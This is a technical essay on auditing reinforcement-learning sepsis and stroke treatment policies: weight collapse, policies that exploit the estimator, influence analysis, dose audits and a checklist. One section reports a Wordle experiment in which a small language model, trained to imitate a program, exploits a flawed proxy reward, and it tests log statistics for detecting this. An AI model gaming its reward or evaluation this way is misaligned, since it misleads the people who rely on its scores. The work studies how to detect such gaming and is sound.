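The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size (ESS). For weights $w_i$ it is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

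Four patients with weights of 1 give 16/4 = 4. If one of them has a weight of 10 instead, the result is 169/103, or about 1.6, because that patient now has most of the weight in the estimate.

Without a minimum effective sample size (ESS), selecting policies by estimated value can favor one whose score is unreliable. Liu and colleagues accepted only policies with an ESS of at least 200 on their validation data. When they dropped this rule, one of the value-learning methods produced a policy with a test score of 96.3, higher than any in the table. Its ESS was 1.27, and the bootstrap interval for its score ran from 57 to 100.

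A high ESS, however, does not show that the estimate includes the right patients. In the 100-patient example, 80 patients have a weight of 1 and 20 have a weight of 0, so the ESS is 80 even though the estimate is 13 points too high. Adding one severely ill patient who received the unusual dose, with a weight of 100, lowers the ESS to 180²/10,080, or about 3. The ESS therefore signals the problem only when the data contain some information about that dose.

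### A preference for short records

A patient's weight is a product over the whole stay, so it depends on the length of the stay as well as the severity of illness. If a policy with one fixed recommendation per state matches the doctors' treatment in 70 per cent of windows, independently each time, it matches throughout 24 per cent of 4-window stays and 1 per cent of 13-window stays.

Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in sepsis data. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 windows for the whole group, so a policy for managing several days of intensive care was scored on much shorter stays. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action gave a non-zero weight to only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 windows.

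Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that this can make the worse of two policies score higher. Half of the records in their artificial task have 2 steps and half have 80. Action X earns 1 point per step in the short records and nothing in the long ones, while action Y does the reverse. The recorded data come from choosing between X and Y at random. One new policy chooses X 99 per cent of the time and earns about 1.4 points per record on average, while the other chooses Y 99 per cent of the time and earns about 39.6. In 100 simulations, the median weighted estimates were 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

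Each step that agrees with the second policy multiplies a record's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A typical 80-step record agrees half the time and ends up with a weight of about $10^{-56}$. A record that agreed at every step would have a weight of about $5\times10^{23}$, but only about one in $10^{24}$ does. Ordinary importance sampling is right on average because of such records, and no real database will contain one. The estimate is therefore based on the short records, where Y earns almost nothing.

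Doroudi and colleagues suggest computing a separate weighted estimate for each record length, then combining the estimates according to how common each length is. With 1,000 records, this method chose the better policy every time in their task. But their task fixes the length of each record in advance, while in intensive care a treatment can shorten the record by curing or killing the patient. They offer a rough correction for that case and say it needs more work.

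### Giving no drugs at all

The selection can favour a policy, even one that nobody designed to exploit it. Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and one weighted estimator ranked it above the learned policy, random treatment and the doctors' decisions. The estimator gave weight only to patients who had received neither treatment, and doctors had mostly left those patients untreated because they were less ill. No algorithm had searched for this policy, so its high score is a flaw in the evaluation, which becomes reward hacking when an algorithm maximizes the same estimate.

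Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how common such results are. They compared ten policies on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using nine measures, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies ignored the patient's condition. The table shows weighted importance sampling estimates for some of the policies on the full test set. The first reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital, and the second combines survival with changes in SOFA and lactate.

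| Policy | Survival reward | SOFA and lactate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 61.54 | 9.47 |
| No drugs for anyone | 84.29 | 13.34 |
| Random doses | 86.80 | 16.26 |
| Doses drawn at their overall frequency | 86.87 | 16.43 |
| Highest dose of both drugs for everyone | −89.05 | −12.25 |
| Deep Q-network | 87.62 | 12.41 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.37 | 13.84 |

A paper that left out the simple policies could report that conservative Q-learning beat the clinicians by 28 points, without showing that random doses beat them by 25. On the second reward, random doses scored higher than all four reinforcement learning algorithms in the study.

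Giving no drugs probably scored 84.29 because nearly all the weight fell on one patient, or a very small number of them, who survived at the end of an 18-window record. The discounted return of such a patient is $100\times0.99^{17}$, which equals the score. Two of the learned policies and a policy that alternated at random between no drugs and the maximum had exactly the same score, and capping every weight at 1 didn't change it. The weighting generally favors short records because most long ones lose their weight, but a long record, such as one with 18 windows, can outweigh all the others if it happens to match the policy's choices, because many ratios above 1 are multiplied together.

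A patient gets one of these extreme weights when the estimated probability of the doctors' choice is small, and Luo and colleagues found that the model of the doctors made its largest errors at small probabilities. Recalibrating that model made the largest weights even larger. A doubly robust estimator gave the no-drug policy a value of −0.95 on the same ±100 scale, about 85 points below the other estimate.

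### Evaluation in 2026

Recent studies often report several estimators and look for agreement. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, found that their learned policy scored higher than the clinicians on all three of their measures:

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
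| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The three measures give the same ranking but different values for the clinicians' treatment. The first two values differ by about 9 points, while the learned policy's advantage is less than 1 point on each. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* drew a more cautious conclusion. Its policies sensibly gave more vasopressor at lower blood pressures, but the estimates varied substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped.

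Some studies now publish the weights as well. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an ESS of 1.0 out of 500 patients for a random policy and for a value-learning policy used as a comparison. Under the value-learning policy, one patient had 499.9 of the 500 units of weight, even though the researchers had capped the ratio at each step at 20. Because the ratios are multiplied together, four steps at the cap already give a weight of 160,000. According to the paper, its results estimate outcomes under a particular evaluation protocol and do not identify effects on mortality.

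The problem also occurs outside sepsis and in large databases. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. One policy, learned by conservative Q-learning, was evaluated on 44,894 patients, but its ESS was 93.6, or 0.21 per cent of the sample, and the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. The paper cites a common rule of thumb that the ESS should be at least 10 per cent of the sample. By that standard, the eligible-actions policy in sepsis passes with 15 per cent, and the two policies below it in the table just fail.

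The stroke study also required two estimates, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights and fitted Q-evaluation, to agree within 0.02. They differed by 0.055, so the policy's apparent gain failed this check too. With a reward adjusted for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007, which passed. The agreement is a useful sign, but it doesn't make up for the missing patients, and some of it is built in because a doubly robust estimate starts from a fitted model of outcomes and uses the weighted patients only to correct it.

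### Does a low effective sample size indicate hacking?

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 experiment, tested whether a collapsed ESS is evidence that a policy is exploiting its reward. A small language model played the word-guessing game Wordle with 156 possible words, so the author could calculate every importance weight exactly and run each policy to measure its true performance.

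The proxy reward gave too much credit for guessed letters that were in the secret word but in the wrong place. The true score measured how often and how quickly the model solved the game. Seven attempts to produce hacking by reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the model to imitate a program that exploited the proxy. The evaluation covered three hacked policies, used 2,000 games recorded from an ordinary policy, and set the minimum effective sample size (ESS) at 5 per cent.

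All three hacked policies had an ESS of 0.00 as a share of the games. But a policy with about twice the ordinary policy's true score also failed, at 0.03, while one that had become worse on both the proxy and the true score passed at 0.12. The ESS measured how far a policy had moved from the recorded play, and a large improvement can move it as far as an exploit does.

The author then compared one hacked policy with a harmless one whose weights had a similar variance. Four of six statistics, including the ESS, differed between the two policies in the direction expected of hacking. The author had also decided in advance to test whether each statistic tracked the gap between proxy and true score more closely than it tracked distance from the recorded play, and none of the six passed.

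A better measure was the share of a policy's choices that the ordinary policy almost never made. It was at most 5 per cent for the harmless policies, 12 per cent for the worse one, and 15 or 16 per cent for the hacked ones. The author calls this a candidate pattern, not a detector, because a hacked policy could stick to familiar choices and a good one could prefer unusual ones. Also, all the hacked policies exploited the same proxy, and the experiment used only one random seed.

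The Wordle policies exploited a flawed reward, whereas a policy that sets aside deaths exploits the way its performance is estimated, so the Wordle experiment doesn't test that failure directly. But it does illustrate why a low ESS can't show whether a sepsis policy is good or bad. With an ESS of 1 in 500, the policy may be dangerous, useless or much better than current practice, and the records contain too few comparable patients to tell which. In the Wordle experiment, each policy could play 200 more games to find out.

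## How to detect that a policy relies on the record

Researchers can check whether a sepsis policy relies on the record without trying it on patients. They can change the stored records, the policy's inputs or the hospital that supplies the data, and see whether the policy's score or doses change in ways that physiology does not explain.

### Removing one record at a time

Influence analysis measures how much the estimated value of a policy depends on a single item in the data. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed it for fitted Q-evaluation and importance sampling. A transition is one step of a recorded stay: a state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. If $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the data and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$, the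 influence of that transition and its relative size are

$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v,\qquad \tilde I_j=\frac{|I_j|}{|\hat v|}.$$

The researchers flag a transition when its relative influence exceeds 5 per cent, and show it to a doctor with the data from before and after it. If the doctor considers it a typical response to treatment, the estimate becomes more credible. If it looks like an error, the researchers can correct or remove it and repeat the evaluation. No doctor is needed when a flagged transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy would give next, because the data then cannot support an evaluation of that policy.

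The team tested the method on MIMIC-III patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They learned a policy from 346 stays and evaluated it on another 346, which contained 6,863 transitions. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar states, and its reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure. Six transitions exceeded the 5 per cent limit.

In one of these transitions, a patient's arterial pressure dropped sharply and nobody treated it. Removing the transition changed the estimate by 29 per cent. The pressure was stable before and after, the patient was alert and urine output was normal, so an intensive care doctor judged the reading to be an error or a brief, clinically unimportant fall. When the researchers replaced it with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, the transition no longer exceeded the limit. Such errors had a large effect because the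 researchers defined the state using the lowest blood pressure since the previous decision, so normal readings could not offset a false low one.

Another flagged patient suddenly became less conscious as blood pressure fell, but the table recorded fluids only at the next step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong timestamp. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and again the flag disappeared. The correction is plausible, but a real delay in treatment would look the same in the table, so the flag's disappearance doesn't confirm that the timestamp was wrong.

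Influence analysis is good at finding isolated errors like these and poor at finding errors that affect many records. If an estimate is the average of $N$ similar records, removing record $j$, with value $y_j$, changes it by

$$\frac{\hat v-y_j}{N-1}.$$

Suppose 100 similar records should all have a value of 60, but a charting artefact raises 50 of them to 100. The average is then 80, which is 20 points too high. Removing one affected record lowers the average by 20/99, or about 0.2 points. That is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the average, so the 5 per cent rule flags none of the affected records.

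The same code processes every stay, so carried-forward values, four-hour averages and artificial endings all spread in this way. In the example, removing all 50 affected records at once would bring the average back to 60. Researchers who suspect an artefact could therefore remove or correct a whole group of records, such as every stay that the code cut off at the twentieth window. They would need to allow for the resulting change in the mix of patients.

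A patient who dominates an evaluation can also escape the rule if the outcome agrees with everyone else's. For weighted importance sampling, with total weight $W$, removing patient $j$ changes the estimate by

$$\frac{w_j}{W-w_j}\,(\hat v-G_j).$$

Low influence does not guarantee an adequate effective sample size. In the earlier example, one severely ill patient had a weight of 100 and the 80 moderately ill patients had a weight of 1 each. If the severely ill patient survived, removing that patient lowers the estimated survival from 97.8 to 95 per cent. The relative influence is 2.8 per cent, which is below the limit, even though this patient carries more than half of the total weight. If the patient died, removal more than doubles the estimate.

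Whether a stay exceeds the 5 per cent limit also depends on how the researchers code the reward. Suppose a policy's estimated survival is 90 per cent and removing one stay changes it by 4 percentage points. With rewards of 100 for survival and 0 for death, the stay's relative influence is 4/90, or 4.4 per cent. With the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 and −100, the policy's estimated value is 80 and the change is 8, so the same stay has a relative influence of 10 per cent.

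Gottesman and colleagues warn that the absence of flags does not rule out other failures. In a simulator of tumour treatment, they also found that the most influential patients differed among three versions of importance sampling applied to the same data. A researcher who reports several estimators should therefore run the analysis separately for each.

### Changing a blood value and measuring the dose

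A counterfactual audit changes an input to a finished policy and measures how the recommended dose responds. It does not require estimating survival, so it avoids the problems of off-policy evaluation. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, which Ren and Liao presented at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026, contains three such audits. The audits compare the two models described earlier in the discussion of comfort care, one that copies doctors and one that learns partly from rewards.

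In the lactate audit, the researchers set lactate to 15 artificial levels, from 2 standard deviations below the average to 5 above it. They held each level for six four-hour windows and left everything else unchanged. The rank correlation between lactate and average treatment intensity was −0.67 for the copying model and +1.00 for the other model.

The paper's abstract describes the failure as a reduction in vasopressors as lactate rises. But the audit measured a combination of both treatments,

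$$\sqrt{\text{fluid}^2+\text{vasopressor}^2},$$

so a fall could come from either. There is more direct evidence about vasopressors in a different audit, which lowered arterial pressure in ten steps, first alone and then together with a rising heart rate and lactate. A sensible policy should raise vasopressors faster when all three get worse. The copying model responded almost identically in both scenarios on MIMIC-III. On MIMIC-IV, it recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate also worsened. The other model recommended more in both databases.

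Standard evaluation had favoured the copying model, which also had a much smaller error in predicting doctors' doses, so the audit found a problem that those scores had not revealed. Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a rank correlation of +1.00 means only that the average dose rose at every step. A total rise of 0.1 per cent would have given the same correlation as the actual rise of about 10 per cent. The average over all patients can also rise while doses fall for one group.

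Some of the invented patients were unrealistic, so the models were extrapolating. For example, a person whose lactate stays 5 standard deviations above average for a whole day would rarely have otherwise unchanged blood results. The audit also judges policies against treatment guidelines, so it would fail a policy that had discovered better treatment than the guidelines recommend. Ren and Liao present the audit as a necessary safety screen that cannot show that a policy benefits patients.

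Their remaining audit comes closer to testing for irrelevant patterns. They added random noise to creatinine and measured how much the doses changed, assuming that small changes in it should not affect circulatory support. The copying model's doses changed about twice as much. The assumption is debatable, since kidney function can matter when doctors decide on fluids. The audit would also give a perfect score to a policy that gave everyone the same dose.

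A researcher could use the same technique to test reliance on the record more directly. They would hold the lactate at 1.8 and change only its age, the number of earlier tests or the indicator for a missing result. They could also keep the original readings and move the window edges by an hour. The patient's body is identical in each comparison, so any change in dose must come from the recording process.

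That change may be reasonable, because an eight-hour-old lactate is less reliable than a new one. The audit can measure the size of the change, but deciding whether it is justified takes a clinical argument. The audit also cannot detect a policy that responds to lactate in the right direction but sets doses too high at every lactate level. The high vasopressor doses for the bypass patient might pass a lactate audit.

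### Are the compared patients alike?

Importance sampling is supposed to correct for the fact that doctors treat sicker patients differently, and covariate balance is a check on whether it has. Suppose 50 patients are severely ill and 50 mildly ill, and doctors give a drug to 40 of the severely ill and 10 of the mildly ill. Severely ill patients then make up 80 per cent of the treated group and 20 per cent of the untreated group.

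To balance the groups, each patient is weighted by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. The 40 severely ill patients on the drug count 1/0.8 each and the 10 mildly ill patients count 1/0.2 each, so each set totals 50. Severely ill patients now make up half of the treated group and, by the same calculation, half of the untreated group. If the model of the doctors had wrongly given every patient a 50 per cent chance of treatment, the treated group would still be 80 per cent severely ill and the untreated group 20 per cent, and the check would reveal the error.

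Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this to sepsis stays of up to 18 four-hour windows. Over several windows, the weight becomes

$$\frac{1}{\prod_{t'=0}^{t}p(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})},$$

and the check compares patients who received one whole sequence of treatments with patients who received another. With 25 possible treatments there are 625 sequences after two windows and 15,625 after three, so hardly any patients share the same one for long.

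The weighted groups never met the usual standard for balance, a standardized difference below 0.25. A more lenient test is whether weighting makes the groups more alike than they were before. For the typical patient variable, it did so for the first three windows in the training data and the first two in the test data, but after that it made them less alike. When the researchers considered only fluids, which leaves five possible treatments, the improvement lasted four windows in the test data.

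Researchers often limit extreme weights by capping them or dividing them by their total. Spear and colleagues showed that both methods only appear to improve balance throughout the stay. If doctors choose each recorded dose with a probability of 0.3, a patient's weight after ten windows is about 170,000. With a cap of 1,000, nearly everyone reaches the cap and has the same weight, so the comparison is effectively unweighted. Dividing by the total has a similar effect when few patients share a sequence. If only one patient remains, that patient's weight is 1 whatever the model of the doctors predicts.

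Even the uncapped results were misleading at first. Some weights were so large that the computer stored their variance as infinity, so the researchers had to leave out those comparisons. In the remaining ones, balance seemed to improve later in the stay.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either existing sepsis studies are biased or the available balance checks do not work over long stays. Their results cannot show which is true. Either way, an evaluation that relies on weights over 18 windows lacks support.

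They also describe the check as a test for hidden confounding, which overstates what it can detect. A correct model of how doctors respond to the recorded variables will balance those variables even if doctors also responded to something unrecorded. In the example, the groups could be equally ill according to the recorded variables while only one of them included patients in comfort care. Balancing the groups can also do harm if the table has look-ahead bias. When the state contains blood pressures measured after the drug was given, weighting to balance them removes part of the drug's effect.

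To find out whether an evaluation depends on record-keeping, researchers could add the number of tests, the age of each result and the frequency of charting to the variables they check. If staff tested one weighted group twice as often as the other, part of the estimated difference may come from testing habits. This check cannot detect a mistake in the reward because it does not use outcomes.

### Taking severity out of the reward

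The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* tested the reward. Its author, Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK, trained policies to choose among six drug regimens, using records from Korean hospitals. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Much of that outcome is settled by the time the patient arrives, and a model given only pre-treatment information explained 70 per cent of the variation.

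Rhee therefore replaced the disability score $m$ with its difference from the score $\hat m(x_0)$ that the model predicted from the patient's condition on arrival:

$$r=-\frac{m-\hat m(x_0)}{6}.$$

A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends up at 3 earns a reward of +1/6, while a patient with a predicted score of 0 who ends up at 1 earns −1/6, even though the second patient is less disabled. The table shows how much each learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation.

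| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Disability at three months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Disability and deterioration, both minus predictions | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
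| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so the largest gain is only 8 per cent of a point. None of the gains is statistically distinguishable from zero after the adjustment.

In a correct evaluation, subtracting a prediction based on a patient's condition on arrival changes the value of every policy by the same amount, because a policy cannot change that condition. If the adjustment changes the gap between two fixed policies, something is wrong with the estimate.

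Among the 100 patients from the previous section, the doctors' survival rate was 86 per cent, but the new policy scored 95 because the severely ill patients had no weight in its score. Suppose a model predicts 95 per cent survival for the moderately ill and 50 per cent for the severely ill. Subtracting predicted from observed survival gives 0 for both the doctors (86 − 86) and the new policy (95 − 95), so the apparent gain of 9 points vanishes. The policy is actually 4 points worse than the doctors, but the adjustment does not show this because the data contain no severely ill patient who received the dose the policy would give.

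Rhee's explanation is that the evaluation mistook differences in severity for benefits of treatment. This is plausible, but each reward also produced its own learned policy, so the table combines changes in the policies with changes in how the evaluation scored them. The original three-month reward also includes an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which the adjusted version lacks. The one-year comparison avoids this second problem because both versions use the disability score without the penalty or bonus.

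The adjustment may also remove some real benefit. Rhee cautiously estimates that it absorbs up to 27 per cent of the treatment effect. Correcting for a loss that large raises the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still under 3 per cent of a point.

The E-value, a common check for unmeasured confounding, had not revealed a problem. It is the strength of association that an unmeasured factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had a seemingly reassuring E-value of 18.37, but Rhee calculated it with a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error. This formula gives higher values for more precise estimates, so a large database can produce a high E-value for a tiny gain.

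Adjusting the reward for severity does not remove the influence of how data were recorded. The reward also included the change in a stroke severity score over the first 24 hours. That score was missing for about 80 per cent of records, and the code set this part of the reward to zero for them, even in the most heavily adjusted version. The study also left out about 4,900 patients without a three-month disability score, whose strokes had been more severe on average. A policy could therefore pass Rhee's test and still gain reward from patterns in who had a follow-up measurement.

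### Training with and without the record features

In an ablation, researchers remove some of the inputs, retrain the policy and compare the results. To detect reliance on the record, they remove the indicators for missing tests, the counts of measurements, the hours since each result and the times of orders. Training a policy on these features alone, without any blood pressure or laboratory value, is just as useful.

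Suppose doctors achieve 86 per cent survival and the full policy has an estimated survival of 90 per cent. A policy trained only on physiology scores 87, and one trained only on record features scores 89. The record-only policy then achieves three of the four percentage points of apparent gain without direct information about the patient's body. Either the pattern of orders identifies patients who need different doses, or the evaluation overestimates survival under policies that follow the pattern. Ablation shows that the gain depends on the record, but it cannot distinguish these explanations.

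Every version of the policy must be scored with the same evaluator, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from either the policy or the evaluator. In the heparin study, adding the indicators for missing tests only to the evaluator raised the score even though the doses were identical.

Researchers also need to know how much the policy changes when they retrain it with the same features. Retraining alone can change most recommendations, as the repeated clustering of sepsis patients showed. If removing the record features changes half of the doses, that is weak evidence that the policy relies on the record unless retraining with the same features changes far fewer. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues analyse how sensitive a deep-learning sepsis policy is to developers' choices.

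Deleting the columns that record whether a test was done may not remove that information from the data. In the low-blood-pressure study by Gottesman and colleagues, 8 of the 29 state variables recorded only whether staff had taken a measurement. When the algorithm looked for similar patients, whether anyone had ever measured lactate counted as much as the lactate value itself. Many untested patients would still be identifiable without these eight variables, because the researchers filled in their missing values with the population median, and a value that exactly matches the median strongly suggests that nobody ran the test.

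A classifier trained to predict from the remaining inputs whether a patient had the test can check for such traces. If it succeeds, the policy could use the same information. Some success is unavoidable because low blood pressure is itself a reason to order tests, so the most suspicious cases are those where a filled-in number reveals whether the test was done.

Charting also affected which rows the table contained. The same study added a decision point whenever staff charted an arterial pressure below 60 mmHg with no other decision within an hour. A patient whose nurse charted more often could therefore have more decisions in the data. Removing columns leaves these rows in place, so testing whether they matter requires rebuilding the table with a different rule.

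### Another hospital or another department

A policy that relies on one hospital's habits should do worse where staff order tests and chart treatments differently, so it can be tested on data from hospitals that differ in these ways. The AI Clinician's test in 128 hospitals was less demanding than its size suggests, because excluding units without infusion rates had left the hospitals whose infusion records most resembled those in the training data.

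Ren and Liao call their test on MIMIC-IV an external validation, but the patients come from the same Boston hospital as those in MIMIC-III. They report that the copying model became more sensitive to noise in creatinine on the new data. Its sensitivity rose from 0.058 to 0.10 in the single training run shown in their figures, but the average across all five runs hardly changed, from 0.060 to 0.062. The other model's average fell from 0.032 to 0.003. They interpret this as robustness, but a model that had almost stopped responding to its inputs would also have a low sensitivity.

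Emergency departments are a harder test than another ICU. New patients may have no earlier results to carry forward, and staff may order a standard set of tests before they know how ill a patient is, so a missing or old result means something different there. Ren and Liao cite *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, a 2025 paper by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, as independent evidence that policies trained in the ICU have trouble in new clinical settings.

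Applying a policy to patients from a later period can have the same effect as applying it in another place. Rhee trained a stroke policy on patients from before a 2018 guideline change, and its recommendations matched the treatment of later patients only 65.4 per cent of the time. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice can make sepsis tools less accurate, and that evaluations of learned policies may not hold in other settings.

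A policy can fail in a new hospital for reasons other than reliance on the record. The patients may be older or arrive later in their illness, or the hospital may prefer other drugs. A policy that does rely on the record can also succeed there if the two hospitals share the same habits. Differences between hospitals can also come from the evaluation. Across the 20 stroke centres, the policy seemed to offer larger gains where doctors agreed with it less, with a correlation of −0.50. After Rhee adjusted the reward for severity, the correlation was −0.03.

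Researchers can separate the effects of charting from those of the patients' condition by imitating one hospital's recording habits in another hospital's data. They might take patients with hourly blood pressures and keep only every fourth reading, or delete the lactate results that a less thorough unit would not have ordered. The patients and their treatment are the same, so any change in the recommended dose comes from the deleted measurements. Some extra caution may be justified when there is less information, but a systematic shift towards higher or lower doses would need an explanation. This test cannot fill in results that the original hospital never collected.

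### A procedure for one sepsis policy

The steps below apply these methods to a policy built and evaluated like the AI Clinician. They begin with the data table because an error there affects every later result.

1. Follow about 50 stays by hand from the original timestamps to the finished table. Check that every reading in the state comes from before the treatment, which requires the one-step shift, and that a stay cut off in intensive care does not appear as a discharge. This step covers the patient state, the transition model and the timing of the reward.

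2. Rebuild the table with the window edges two hours later, then with 30 windows instead of 20, and train the policy again each time. If the doses change much more than they do with a new random seed, the policy depends on where the researchers drew those lines. This covers the state and the transition model.

3. Train one policy without the record features and another with nothing else, and score both with the same evaluator. A high score for the second policy is a warning about the state and possibly about the evaluation.

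4. Predict each patient's reward from data collected before the first treatment, and subtract the prediction. For a patient with a 30 per cent chance of survival the prediction is −40, so survival earns 140 and death earns −60. Keep the policies fixed, and check whether the gap between the learned policy and the doctors changes. This covers the reward and the evaluation. If the reward also includes lactate or SOFA, repeat the comparison in patients who had those tests on a fixed schedule.

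5. Score some deliberately simple policies, such as no drugs for anyone and random doses, with the same estimator. Report the effective sample size and the number of deaths that carry real weight, and check window by window whether the weighted groups are alike in both physiology and testing. All of this concerns the evaluation.

6. Run influence analysis on single stays, then remove suspicious groups together, such as all censored stays or all windows with an old lactate. With weighted importance sampling this tests the evaluation. Repeating it with fitted Q-evaluation also tests individual transitions.

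7. Raise the lactate and lower the blood pressure in the policy's inputs, and check the direction and size of the change in dose. Then keep the physiology fixed and change only the age of the results or the number of tests. This covers the use of the state. Because the AI Clinician assigns patients to 750 groups, small changes may have no effect until a patient crosses into another group, so the test needs many patients and several sizes of change.

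8. Use trajectory inspection on the patients with the most surprising doses or predicted recoveries. This is mainly a test of the transition model, and it can also reveal a reward that arrives too early.

9. Test the final policy in a hospital or department with different charting habits, without training it again. This covers all four entry points at once, but a failure will not show which of them is responsible.

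Correcting an error in the table produces a new policy, so developers have to repeat the later steps. They should also keep the hospital used in the last step out of every earlier decision. If they adjust hundreds of candidate policies until one passes, the tests become part of the score they are maximizing, and a policy can exploit the tests too.
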